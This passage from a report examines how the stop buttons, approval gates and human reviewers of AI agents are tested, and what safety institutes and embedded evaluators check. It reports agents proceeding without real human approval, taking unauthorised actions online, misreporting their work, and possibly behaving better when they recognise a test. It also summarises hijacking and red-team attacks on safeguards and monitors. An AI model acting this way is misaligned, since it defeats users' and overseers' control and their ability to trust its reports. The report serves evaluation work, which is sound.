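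The three experiments differ in too many ways to show that rarity caused the low rate in the last one, but there is older evidence that rarity can have this effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory suggests that this happens because people who rarely see a bad request come to expect sound ones, and need stronger grounds to reject anything. If the travellers kept their d′ of 2.0 but let their false-alarm rate fall from 5% to 1%, they would catch about 38% of errors instead of 65%. In the seeded test, 26 of their 44 rejections were correct. If one request in a thousand were bad and their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one rejection in 80 would be correct, and travellers who kept stopping good bookings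 would soon learn to stop fewer.

Testing with errors as rare as they are in real use takes many requests. If one request in 200 contains an error, an evaluator needs 8,000 requests to collect 40 errors. Showing many people one error each, as Anthropic did, is more practical than keeping a few people at the screen for weeks, but it can't show how one person changes over months of use.

### Combining the gate and the reviewer

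An approval gate stops a bad action only if the agent asks for approval and the person refuses. If the agent asks before 95% of bad actions (its gate recall) and people reject 65% of those they see, the gate stops 0.95 × 0.65, or about 62%. Out of 1,000 bad actions, 50 go ahead without a prompt and about 332 go ahead because someone approved them. If the agent asked before every bad action, the share stopped would rise only to 65%. If reviewers instead rejected 80% of the bad actions they saw, it would rise to 76%, so the travel company should work on the approval prompts first.

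The multiplication assumes that the gate and the reviewer fail independently, but they may not. A web page that disguises a payment as a free upgrade could fool both the model, which then doesn't ask, and the traveller, who would have approved the payment anyway. Such overlap matters little here. If the reviewers would catch 65% of all the bad actions when shown every one, the share stopped must be between 60% and 65%, however the failures overlap.

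More importantly, changing the gate can change how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose the company raises gate recall to 99% by making the agent ask more often, and the extra prompts tire reviewers until they catch only half of the errors. The share of bad actions stopped then falls from 62% to about 50%, even though the published recall score has improved. At the reviewer hit rate Anthropic measured, even a perfect gate would stop less than 14% of bad actions. Evaluators should therefore measure gate recall and the reviewers' hit rate together, on the same version of the product and with its usual number of needless prompts.

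Overlap between what people and software miss is a bigger problem when one is supposed to catch the other's misses. In Anthropic's figures, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected six of those, or 5%. They rejected 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, or 15%. The commands that got past the software were apparently also harder for people to catch. A person who reviews what such a classifier lets through will probably catch a smaller share of dangerous commands than the testers' overall rate suggests.

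### How regulators test the users of medical devices

Medical device makers already have to consider whether a control works when people use it. An infusion pump can deliver exactly the dose a nurse enters and still kill a patient if the screen makes it easy to enter ten times the intended dose. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on how manufacturers should test for such problems. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes what the agency wants to see when it reviews a device.

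The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm. It then runs a validation test in which people like the intended users perform these tasks with the final design, in realistic conditions and with only the training and instructions real users would get. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and the manufacturer's own employees generally shouldn't take part. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask participants what they think went wrong.

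The FDA sets no pass mark. The manufacturer has to explain the cause of each serious error and show either that it has fixed the design or that the remaining risk is acceptable. The FDA prefers a change to the device over another warning in the manual, because people overlook warnings.

A study with 15 participants is enough to find common problems, but it can't establish a low error rate. A problem that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. A developer would therefore need a small study to find out why people miss things and a large seeded-error test to measure how often they do.

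For the travel agent, the critical tasks would include noticing a wrong booking in time to press Stop and refusing a payment with unacceptable terms. Frequent business travellers and people who book one holiday a year would probably count as separate groups. If four of 15 holidaymakers approve a non-refundable room, evaluators might learn from the interviews that the cancellation terms couldn't be seen on a phone without scrolling down. The company could then move the terms and test again.

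Agents are harder to validate than pumps because the model may not make the mistake the evaluator wants people to catch, so a script has to produce it. The "final design" may also last only until the next update. Repeating the full study every week would be impractical, but a company could repeat it whenever the prompts change or the agent starts asking much more or less often.

### Should anyone rely on a human check?

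Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and cited evidence that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. The policies therefore legitimise systems that governments might otherwise have to fix or abandon, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking. That person may also take the blame for a mistake that few people would have caught.

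The same thing could happen with AI agents, particularly as laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. A travel company could meet a demand for human approval by adding a prompt that nearly everyone clicks through, then tell a customer who lost €240 that they had agreed to the payment.

One reply is that oversight can be designed and measured like any other part of a product. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept much of the criticism and argue that today's agents wear down the skills people need to supervise them. But they want developers to add pauses and displays that help people regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and help them maintain their expertise through practice.

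The evidence for these remedies is still thin. Hossain and colleagues' results support the idea that a better prompt can make people better judges, but people using their best design still let through 24% of bad requests in a test where half the requests were bad. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may well read more carefully when they know the stakes are high, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

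Green's proposal is similar to this reply. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it. Both sides can therefore use seeded-error tests, but they disagree about what should happen without good results. A designer might release the agent and keep improving the prompt, while on Green's view the company shouldn't count the traveller's approval as a safeguard until it has shown that travellers catch bad bookings. Meanwhile, the company could limit the damage with measures that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as a spending cap enforced in code or a free cancellation period on every booking.

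## What do safety institutes and outside evaluators check before release?

Safety institutes and a few private evaluators often get access to an AI product before customers do, so they could find a faulty stop button or other control before anyone depends on it. But they mostly spend that time on other risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

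### Access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test unreleased models because developers let them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US agreements for this access in August 2024, with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. According to Perez, the agreements stayed in force after the institute's reorganisation in 2025, and by May 2026 they also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI uses its access to look for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

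Voluntary agreements can give a government influence. In June 2026, OpenAI protested but delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. No statute required the delay, so Perez attributes the government's leverage to these agreements.

Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created another voluntary route. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model before the public does, so government testing could start more than 30 days before the public launch. The developer can also offer less time or none. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

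The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. An AI travel agent with a broken Stop button wouldn't be covered unless its underlying model was also exceptionally good at hacking.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of models' hacking abilities. The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check whether it covered anything besides hacking.

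### How much time evaluators get

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

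Four business days might be enough to test the travel agent's Stop button if the evaluator had already built the test hotel and bank. With two minutes for each booking and ten minutes of watching afterwards, 299 runs would take about 60 hours on one test system, or six hours on ten copies. Building the test environment would probably take much longer than that. In four days, an evaluator could perhaps verify a control but could hardly validate it, because it would be difficult to recruit 15 holidaymakers in that time and find out whether they notice a wrong booking. It would also be difficult to repeat all the tests after the company fixed a fault.

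### Mostly models and safeguards

Evaluators often receive a model without the product that customers will use. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model, including both institutes, had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved during training, has no stop button, and testers usually run it in their own harness.

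The institutes also test safeguards against misuse. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. In 2025, both institutes attacked several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests to Claude. Anthropic changed the filters' design in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

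Some evaluations examine how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. According to its list of publications, UK AISI also has a Control Red Team that attacks the monitoring software developers use to watch their own models, so "control" in the team's name does not refer to stop buttons.

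These priorities fit UK AISI's stated purpose in working with developers, which is to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading companies make their systems more secure. Testing a user's controls could serve that purpose, but it isn't an obvious priority.

### The ChatGPT agent collaboration

Two projects from 2025 came closer to testing a finished agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent while UK AISI tested the agent's safeguards against biological misuse.

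CAISI got early access to OpenAI's agent, which helped it understand how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. An intruder could have combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

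Such flaws could undermine an approval gate, because an intruder who can act as the user on a shopping site may be able to do so without the agent asking anyone's permission. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention CAISI testing the gate or pressing the stop button. CAISI had seen the agent before release, but it found the flaws in a product that people could already use.

UK AISI's project with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute internal policy documents, models with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so the institute could test others separately, and stopped its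 systems from banning the testers' accounts.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some came from testing the whole product, which revealed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone could have missed these settings, just as it would miss a Stop button whose signal doesn't reach the harness. OpenAI called the whole-product testing "especially beneficial".

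OpenAI wrote this account and chose what to include, so it isn't an independent measure of how well the collaboration worked. It does show that a government institute can get deep access to an agent and test the complete product. The same access would be very useful for testing user controls, since an evaluator who can switch off one protection at a time can find out whether the approval gate or something else stopped a payment.

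### Tests shared between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings safety institutes together to compare methods and run joint tests. In joint tests of agents, its members found that even ordinary, well-meant requests could lead agents to mishandle sensitive data. Human and automated judges sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done well.

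The Singapore and Korean institutes followed this up with a test of data leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks, such as handling refunds, preparing for a new employee's arrival, and booking and paying for a flight through a browser. The institutes checked whether the agents would look up or share more information than the task required, even when nobody tried to trick them.

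Each institute built its own version of the tests. Most of the agents' tools connected to local copies of services such as email and databases, so mistakes couldn't affect the real world. Slack, a workplace messaging service, was too hard to copy, so the agents posted in a real workspace. A second AI model played the user and answered the agent's questions. In the Korean version, the agent had a tool for asking the user questions and had to decide when to use it. In the Singaporean version, the test software alternated turns between the agent and the simulated user.

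For each task, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. They tried to make these factual, asking, for example, whether the agent had put an API key (a password for software) in any email. An AI judge then checked what the agent had sent, because the agent might not mention a leak in its final message.

Baek and colleagues also had to account for agents that looked safe because they had failed early. The safety score left out any criterion that never applied, such as one about the contents of an email the agent didn't send. Suppose the flight-booking task has ten safety criteria, six of which apply only after the agent reaches the payment page. An agent that gets stuck before then is scored on the other four alone and can still get 100%. So they also tracked how often criteria were left out, which shows when an agent's safety wasn't really tested.

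None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but mishandled data, and they sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. Some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. Some simulated users swapped roles with the agent and started doing its job, which would prevent a meaningful test of an approval gate.

The test comes close to testing user controls because the agents had to decide when to consult someone. But the institutes used their own harnesses, so even a stop test in the same set-up would only show whether those harnesses worked. A commercial AI travel agent could still fail that test. The institutes also didn't set out to test how real people use a stop button or an approval prompt.

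### What private evaluators do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. It also reviews developers' own risk assessments. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for a review of a 2025 pilot risk report. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments for work that includes studying autonomous capabilities, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

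Outside evaluators may soon get much more access. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's internal controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

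The accord mainly covers controls that a company uses to monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. The accord also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

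Anthropic was the first to give an evaluator employee-like access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started work. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

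OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

| Evaluator | Company | Published terms | Subject |
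|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, employee-like access | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Early stage, more limited access | Model evaluations, simulated attacks, whether models behave as intended |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
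| Goodfire | OpenAI | Works at OpenAI; will publish findings | Models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds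 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that they don't have employee-level access.

Even full employee-like access wouldn't necessarily help an evaluator study user controls. METR's team at Anthropic can't access customer data, so it presumably can't use that data to check how often a stop command fails or how carefully people read approval prompts.

### Has an outsider tested a stop button?

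No outside test of a product's stop button or approval gate appears in OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT agent collaboration, the published descriptions of the embedded assessments, or the design of the Singapore–Korea test. The parts about confirmations in OpenAI's system cards for Operator, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't include one either. Other system cards and evaluators' reports from 2026 may include one, and institutes don't publish everything they find.

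The closest outside test of these user controls comes from UK AISI's simulated cyber exercises, in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead after its requests for permission had received only automated replies. The exercises tested whether the model waits for a person, but not whether a product's harness would have blocked the action.

The AI Agent Index can count a product as externally tested even if no one has tried its user controls, so a company deciding whether to buy an agent should ask the vendor what the outside evaluator tested.

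### Should institutes test interfaces?

One argument against checking these controls before release is that products change too fast. If an evaluation takes 20 business days (four weeks), a product updated weekly could be four versions ahead by the end. A company might also keep advertising that its stop button passed a government test long after an update broke the button.

Institutes also have skills that are hard to find elsewhere. Few people can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen is dangerous, and fewer can run classified hacking tests, but anyone with an account can test a stop button. Joshi found serious faults in a harness without government help. NPR quotes an estimate from Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, that the whole field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. Testing buttons would leave them less time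 to test for weapons risks.

An evaluator can press Stop from a customer's account, but usually needs the developer's help with other parts of the test, such as replacing the model with a script, reading the harness log or checking whether a login still works after a stop. Joshi had the necessary access because Crewroom was Joshi's own product. UK AISI got similar access from OpenAI, but an ordinary customer probably wouldn't.

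Early testing also protects the first users. CAISI found security flaws that only a sophisticated attacker could have exploited, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. But a stop button that fails during a payment can cost a traveller money on the first day without any attacker, and the company may not find out until customers complain.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence, also argues for testing systems before people rely on them. It describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen acknowledges an order to stop while a helper agent keeps redirecting shipments. The article says contractors should show that a stop order also reaches such helpers. It offers no evidence that safety institutes would be better at this than anyone else, and it gives most of the work to contractors and the officials who buy from them.

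UK AISI has had to stop agents itself. In a cyber evaluation it reported in August 2026, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off, so customers wouldn't normally face the same situation. But as agents get better at hacking, the national security risk that institutes already study comes to depend partly on how quickly someone can stop them.

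Weekly updates are a good reason for institutes not to test every version themselves, but they could still test the launch version, give the developer the test software to run after each update, and occasionally check a later version without warning. It would make sense to limit this testing to stop controls and approval gates on agents that can spend money, delete data or do similar damage, and leave the rest of the interface to customers and hired testers.

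The shortage of time is harder to overcome. An institute with four days and an unanswered question about biological weapons should probably work on that question first. A ready-made test environment would make it easier to test the stop button as well, and the Singapore and Korean institutes have already built much of one. Their flight-booking task has a browser, a payment and a simulated customer. Connecting it to a commercial agent and having the customer press Stop would probably take far less work than starting from nothing.

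## How far can a passed test be trusted?

A passed test shows that a control worked when somebody tried it in one version of a product, as far as the tester could see. A tester with a customer's account sees much less than one who can read the company's logs or source code.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model itself, including its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as source code, documentation and the developer's test results.

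A stop button is part of the harness, so an evaluator could study a model's weights for months without learning whether the button works. For user controls, it is more useful to compare what a tester can do with three kinds of access: the public product, logs and a test account, or source code and staff interviews. The faults below are invented.

| Access | A fault it would reveal in the travel agent | Why less access would miss it |
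|---|---|---|
| Public product only | The agent buys a €15 seat upgrade without asking | The documentation promises a prompt before every purchase |
| Logs and a test account | For 40 seconds after Stop, a helper agent keeps sending the traveller's passport details to hotels to check for rooms | No booking or charge follows, so a customer sees nothing |
| Source code and staff interviews | If the approval service is down for more than a minute, payments go through without a prompt | The service never went down during the tests, so the logs look clean |

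The seat upgrade would appear on the tester's own card statement. The outage rule is much harder to find from outside, because a thousand ordinary bookings might never trigger it. Interviews can reveal things the code doesn't show, such as that staff deliberately switched off the approval service one busy weekend in August.

An evaluator who has the source code should still test the stop button by pressing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. But black-box results describe only the version the evaluator was given, in situations like the ones the evaluator tried, so the paper goes too far when it calls them "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

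Developers still decide how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside evaluators of advanced AI often get only black-box access. The additional access it reports included some unpublished documents, models' written reasoning and one staff interview. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 have much more access, but they are an exception.

### What outsiders learned about consent buttons

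Researchers have tested the privacy controls on tens of thousands of websites without asking the owners' permission. Clicking "reject" on a cookie notice is supposed to refuse tracking, which is often done with cookies, small files that a site stores in the visitor's browser. Californians can also turn on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends every site they visit a request not to sell or share their data. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must obey that request.

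*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used software to click "reject" on sites popular in Europe and record the cookies set afterwards. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) ran a similar test from the UK and counted requests to trackers. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) both sent the Californian opt-out signal and checked whether sites recorded it.

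| Study | Sites visited | Sites in the result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2023 site list | 97,090 | 16,231 with a reject button | 65.4% set analytics or advertising cookies after "reject" |
| Hausladen and colleagues, December 2023 to April 2024 | 11,708 | 3,226 to 3,566 per crawl | 55% to 57% didn't record the opt-out in every format they used |
| Aziz and Wilson, August 2025 | 7,896 | 1,310 with an older consent format; 1,092 with a newer one | 53% didn't record the opt-out, in either format |
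| Clarke and Mehrnezhad, May 2026 | 3,000 | 602 where "reject" could be clicked | 62% made more tracker requests than before any choice |

Most sites failed in every study, but the studies define failure differently, which can greatly change the result. Matte and colleagues found that 5% of sites in an advertising-industry consent scheme ignored a rejection. Bouhoula and colleagues compare this with their own figure for sites in the same scheme, 81.9%. The figures probably differ because Matte's team checked whether a site had stored the visitor's choice, while Bouhoula's checked which cookies it set. A site can record a "no" and still track the visitor, much as Joshi's harness reported an abort but let the command finish.

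The 62% in the UK study needs similar care. Sites with a notice made an average of 43.4 tracker requests before the visitor chose anything, 44.5 after a rejection and 218.5 after an acceptance. Of the 590 sites where Clarke and Mehrnezhad could compare the two choices, 451 made fewer requests after "reject" than after "accept". The reject button therefore prevents most of the extra tracking, but seldom removes tracking that began before the visitor chose. Some of the small increases after a rejection may be variation between page loads.

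Automated tests make mistakes too. Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found 78 that ignored a rejection. Their software had detected 49 of these and wrongly flagged five other sites, so its reports of violations were usually right, but it missed more than a third of the violations. A well-made settings page is also poor evidence that the settings work. The study found that the most popular sites were more likely both to offer a reject button and to ignore it. Among each country's top thousand sites, 70.1% ignored a rejection, compared with 57.2% in the least popular group.

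Aziz and Wilson also looked for where opt-outs get lost. In one crawl, they replaced each site's consent record with their own, which always listed the visitor as opted out. Even then, half of the 20 busiest advertisers they examined received the opt-out in fewer than 10% of requests. The test rules out one cause of failure and leaves only the later steps, much like replacing an agent's model with a script.

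Only 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels (invisible images used for tracking) after an opt-out, but the researchers couldn't establish how much of the remaining tracking broke the law. California lets a site keep sending data to "service providers" whose contracts restrict how they use it, and those contracts are private.

In March 2026, the privacy company webXray visited 7,587 websites popular in California with and without a signal opting out of tracking, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites webXray checked set advertising cookies despite the opt-out. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* gives the alleged failure rates as 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft.

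All three companies objected. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, Microsoft said some cookies are necessary for operations, and Meta said the signal restricts the sharing of data, not its collection. The companies have an obvious interest in disputing the audit, but webXray also has an interest in the result because it sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out.

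A travel company could similarly object that a request its agent sent after Stop was only a cancellation message. This is another reason to agree beforehand on which leftover effects are permitted.

### Why it is harder to watch an agent stop

Most web tracking passes through the visitor's own browser, where a tester can record it. The webXray report describes Google's failures as "easy to find in network traffic". The AI travel agent, however, runs on the company's server and sends its requests to the hotel from there, so a customer who presses Stop can only watch the screen, check the card account and wait for emails.

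Even on the web, evaluators can't see the whole process. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls it a fundamental design flaw that sites still contact advertisers after a visitor opts out, attaching a note about the opt-out and leaving the advertisers to discard the data. A stop request has the same weakness when the harness passes it to another company's service, because the evaluator may see the message leave without learning whether the service acted on it.

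Users also usually click "Reject" before most of the tracking starts, but they press Stop in the middle of a task. The nearest web equivalent of Stop is withdrawing consent after giving it. Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether sites store a withdrawal correctly, delete the cookies that needed consent, and tell the third parties that collected the data. For an agent, an evaluator would have to check that the harness recorded the stop, that the agent lost its logins, and that every helper agent was told about the stop.

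Agents are slower to test as well. Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawler took a median of 163 seconds to visit each site three times. Testing a single press of the travel agent's Stop button takes about twelve minutes, including the watching period, and requires a test hotel. The agent may also take different steps each time it attempts the same booking. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several agents together, adds many sources of variation to the result.

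### Did the tester have the customers' version?

Outside evaluators often get an early checkpoint instead of the finished product, and even the finished product can differ between customers. A company can switch features on and off from its servers, so two customers with the same version number may have different approval gates. An app may also behave differently from country to country. Aziz and Wilson ran their crawls from Californian internet addresses, and Bouhoula and colleagues ran theirs from German ones, so that the right privacy laws applied. A travel company that operates in both places may need a test in each.

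Before a stop test, the evaluator should record which features the company controls from its servers, along with the versions and settings. The evaluator can check downloadable files with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested app has the same hash as the one in the app store, the two are almost certainly identical. The evaluator can't use this hash to check the company's servers, where most of the travel agent's harness runs.

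Evaluators can check more directly by buying an ordinary account after release and repeating part of the test. Suppose the agent asked for approval before 95 of 100 purchases in the version supplied for testing, but before only 80 of 100 on the ordinary account. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, so the evaluator should look for a difference between the versions. If the second figure were 92, chance could explain the gap.

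### How long does a result last?

Suppose the travel company updates its software every week, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking the Stop button. After 26 updates, the chance that at least one has broken it is 1 − 0.98^26, or about 41%. So a flawless test from six months ago is weak evidence that the button works today, even if the test included many presses.

The website studies suggest that some results go out of date much faster than others. Hausladen and colleagues crawled the same list of sites repeatedly, and the share that fully recorded the opt-out barely changed, from 44% in December 2023 to 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April. But Aziz and Wilson report that only 15% of sites using the newer consent format recorded the opt-out correctly in that format in April 2024, compared with the 47% they found in August 2025. The two studies used different samples, and Aziz and Wilson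 counted a site as compliant if any one relevant section of its record was right, so the real improvement may be smaller.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual products. If a hundred sites fix their opt-outs while a hundred others break theirs, the average stays the same. Someone who relies on the travel agent therefore needs a new test of the travel agent itself, even if the industry trend is reassuring.

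An expiry date alone won't solve this, because an update can break a control the day after a test. The report should also list the changes that void its results. For the travel agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions to it | All model-judged controls; stops while helper agents are running |
| New harness build | The stop button; every route through the approval gate |
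| New payment tool or partner | Gate recall for that route; stops during payment |
| New layout or wording of prompts | Whether people notice bad requests |
| Restart or recovery code | Whether stopped tasks stay stopped |

The company has to tell the evaluator about these changes, since a customer may not notice a new model if the screen looks the same. If the company won't, a short repeat test every week would at least catch large faults.

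### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if its input suggests that no real money is involved. It might request approval more carefully because someone seems likely to check, or pay without approval because a fake payment seems harmless. A test can therefore make the product look better or worse than it is. Some agents in the Singapore–Korea test seemed to notice the simulation, and in the UK exercises GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised replies as automated.

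A model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test is more worrying. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test runs and fails at a rate f in the others. The evaluator then sees a failure rate of (1 − r) × f. After 299 clean runs, the upper bound on that rate is about 1%, so the upper bound on f is 1% divided by (1 − r). A model that recognised 80% of the tests could still fail in up to about 5% of real cases, and one that recognised 95% could fail in up to about 20%.

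The evaluator won't know how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test gives only a rough estimate, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The evaluator can also run the same purchase in two settings, one with an obviously fake hotel and one with a realistic website, names and card details. If the model asks for the required approval 99% of the time with the fake hotel and 90% with the realistic one, it may be behaving better when it recognizes a test, though the realistic site may also be harder to use.

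Web researchers Aziz and Wilson dealt with a similar problem by making their crawler scroll at a varying pace, as a person might, and hiding signs of automation that a site could detect. An evaluator can likewise use ordinary account names and plausible trips, and avoid sending 300 identical bookings in an hour. A company could also write code that treats known test accounts differently, so some tests should come from accounts that the company can't recognize as test accounts.

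A model's ability to recognize a test matters much less for a control enforced in code, because the evaluator can test the control with a script in place of the model. For a control that depends on a model's judgment, realistic tests are the best option before release, but they have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

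### Evaluators who want to be invited back

An evaluator who needs a developer's logs and unreleased products has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The news organisation CalMatters reported the testimony.

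In the remarks CalMatters quotes, Saurous did not say that METR had changed or withheld a finding. But the statement was hardly in METR's interest, so it is more credible than the same complaint from a critic. Payment is a related problem. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

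This kind of pressure could make a report misleading without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose the travel agent stops late once in 299 presses, and the company blames a network glitch. An evaluator who hopes to return next year may agree to repeat the run and leave out the late stop. The report would then give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, when the correct bound, counting the late stop, is about 1.6%. The evaluator could also avoid pressing Stop during payments, or describe a serious fault as "an opportunity for improvement".

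Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator can sign a contract that fixes the test plan and the rules for excluding runs, makes payment independent of the result, and lets the evaluator publish failures once the developer has had time to repair them. Even with these protections, the evaluator can still want the developer to hire it again. A California proposal would go further by having the state, instead of the developer, choose who evaluates a product.

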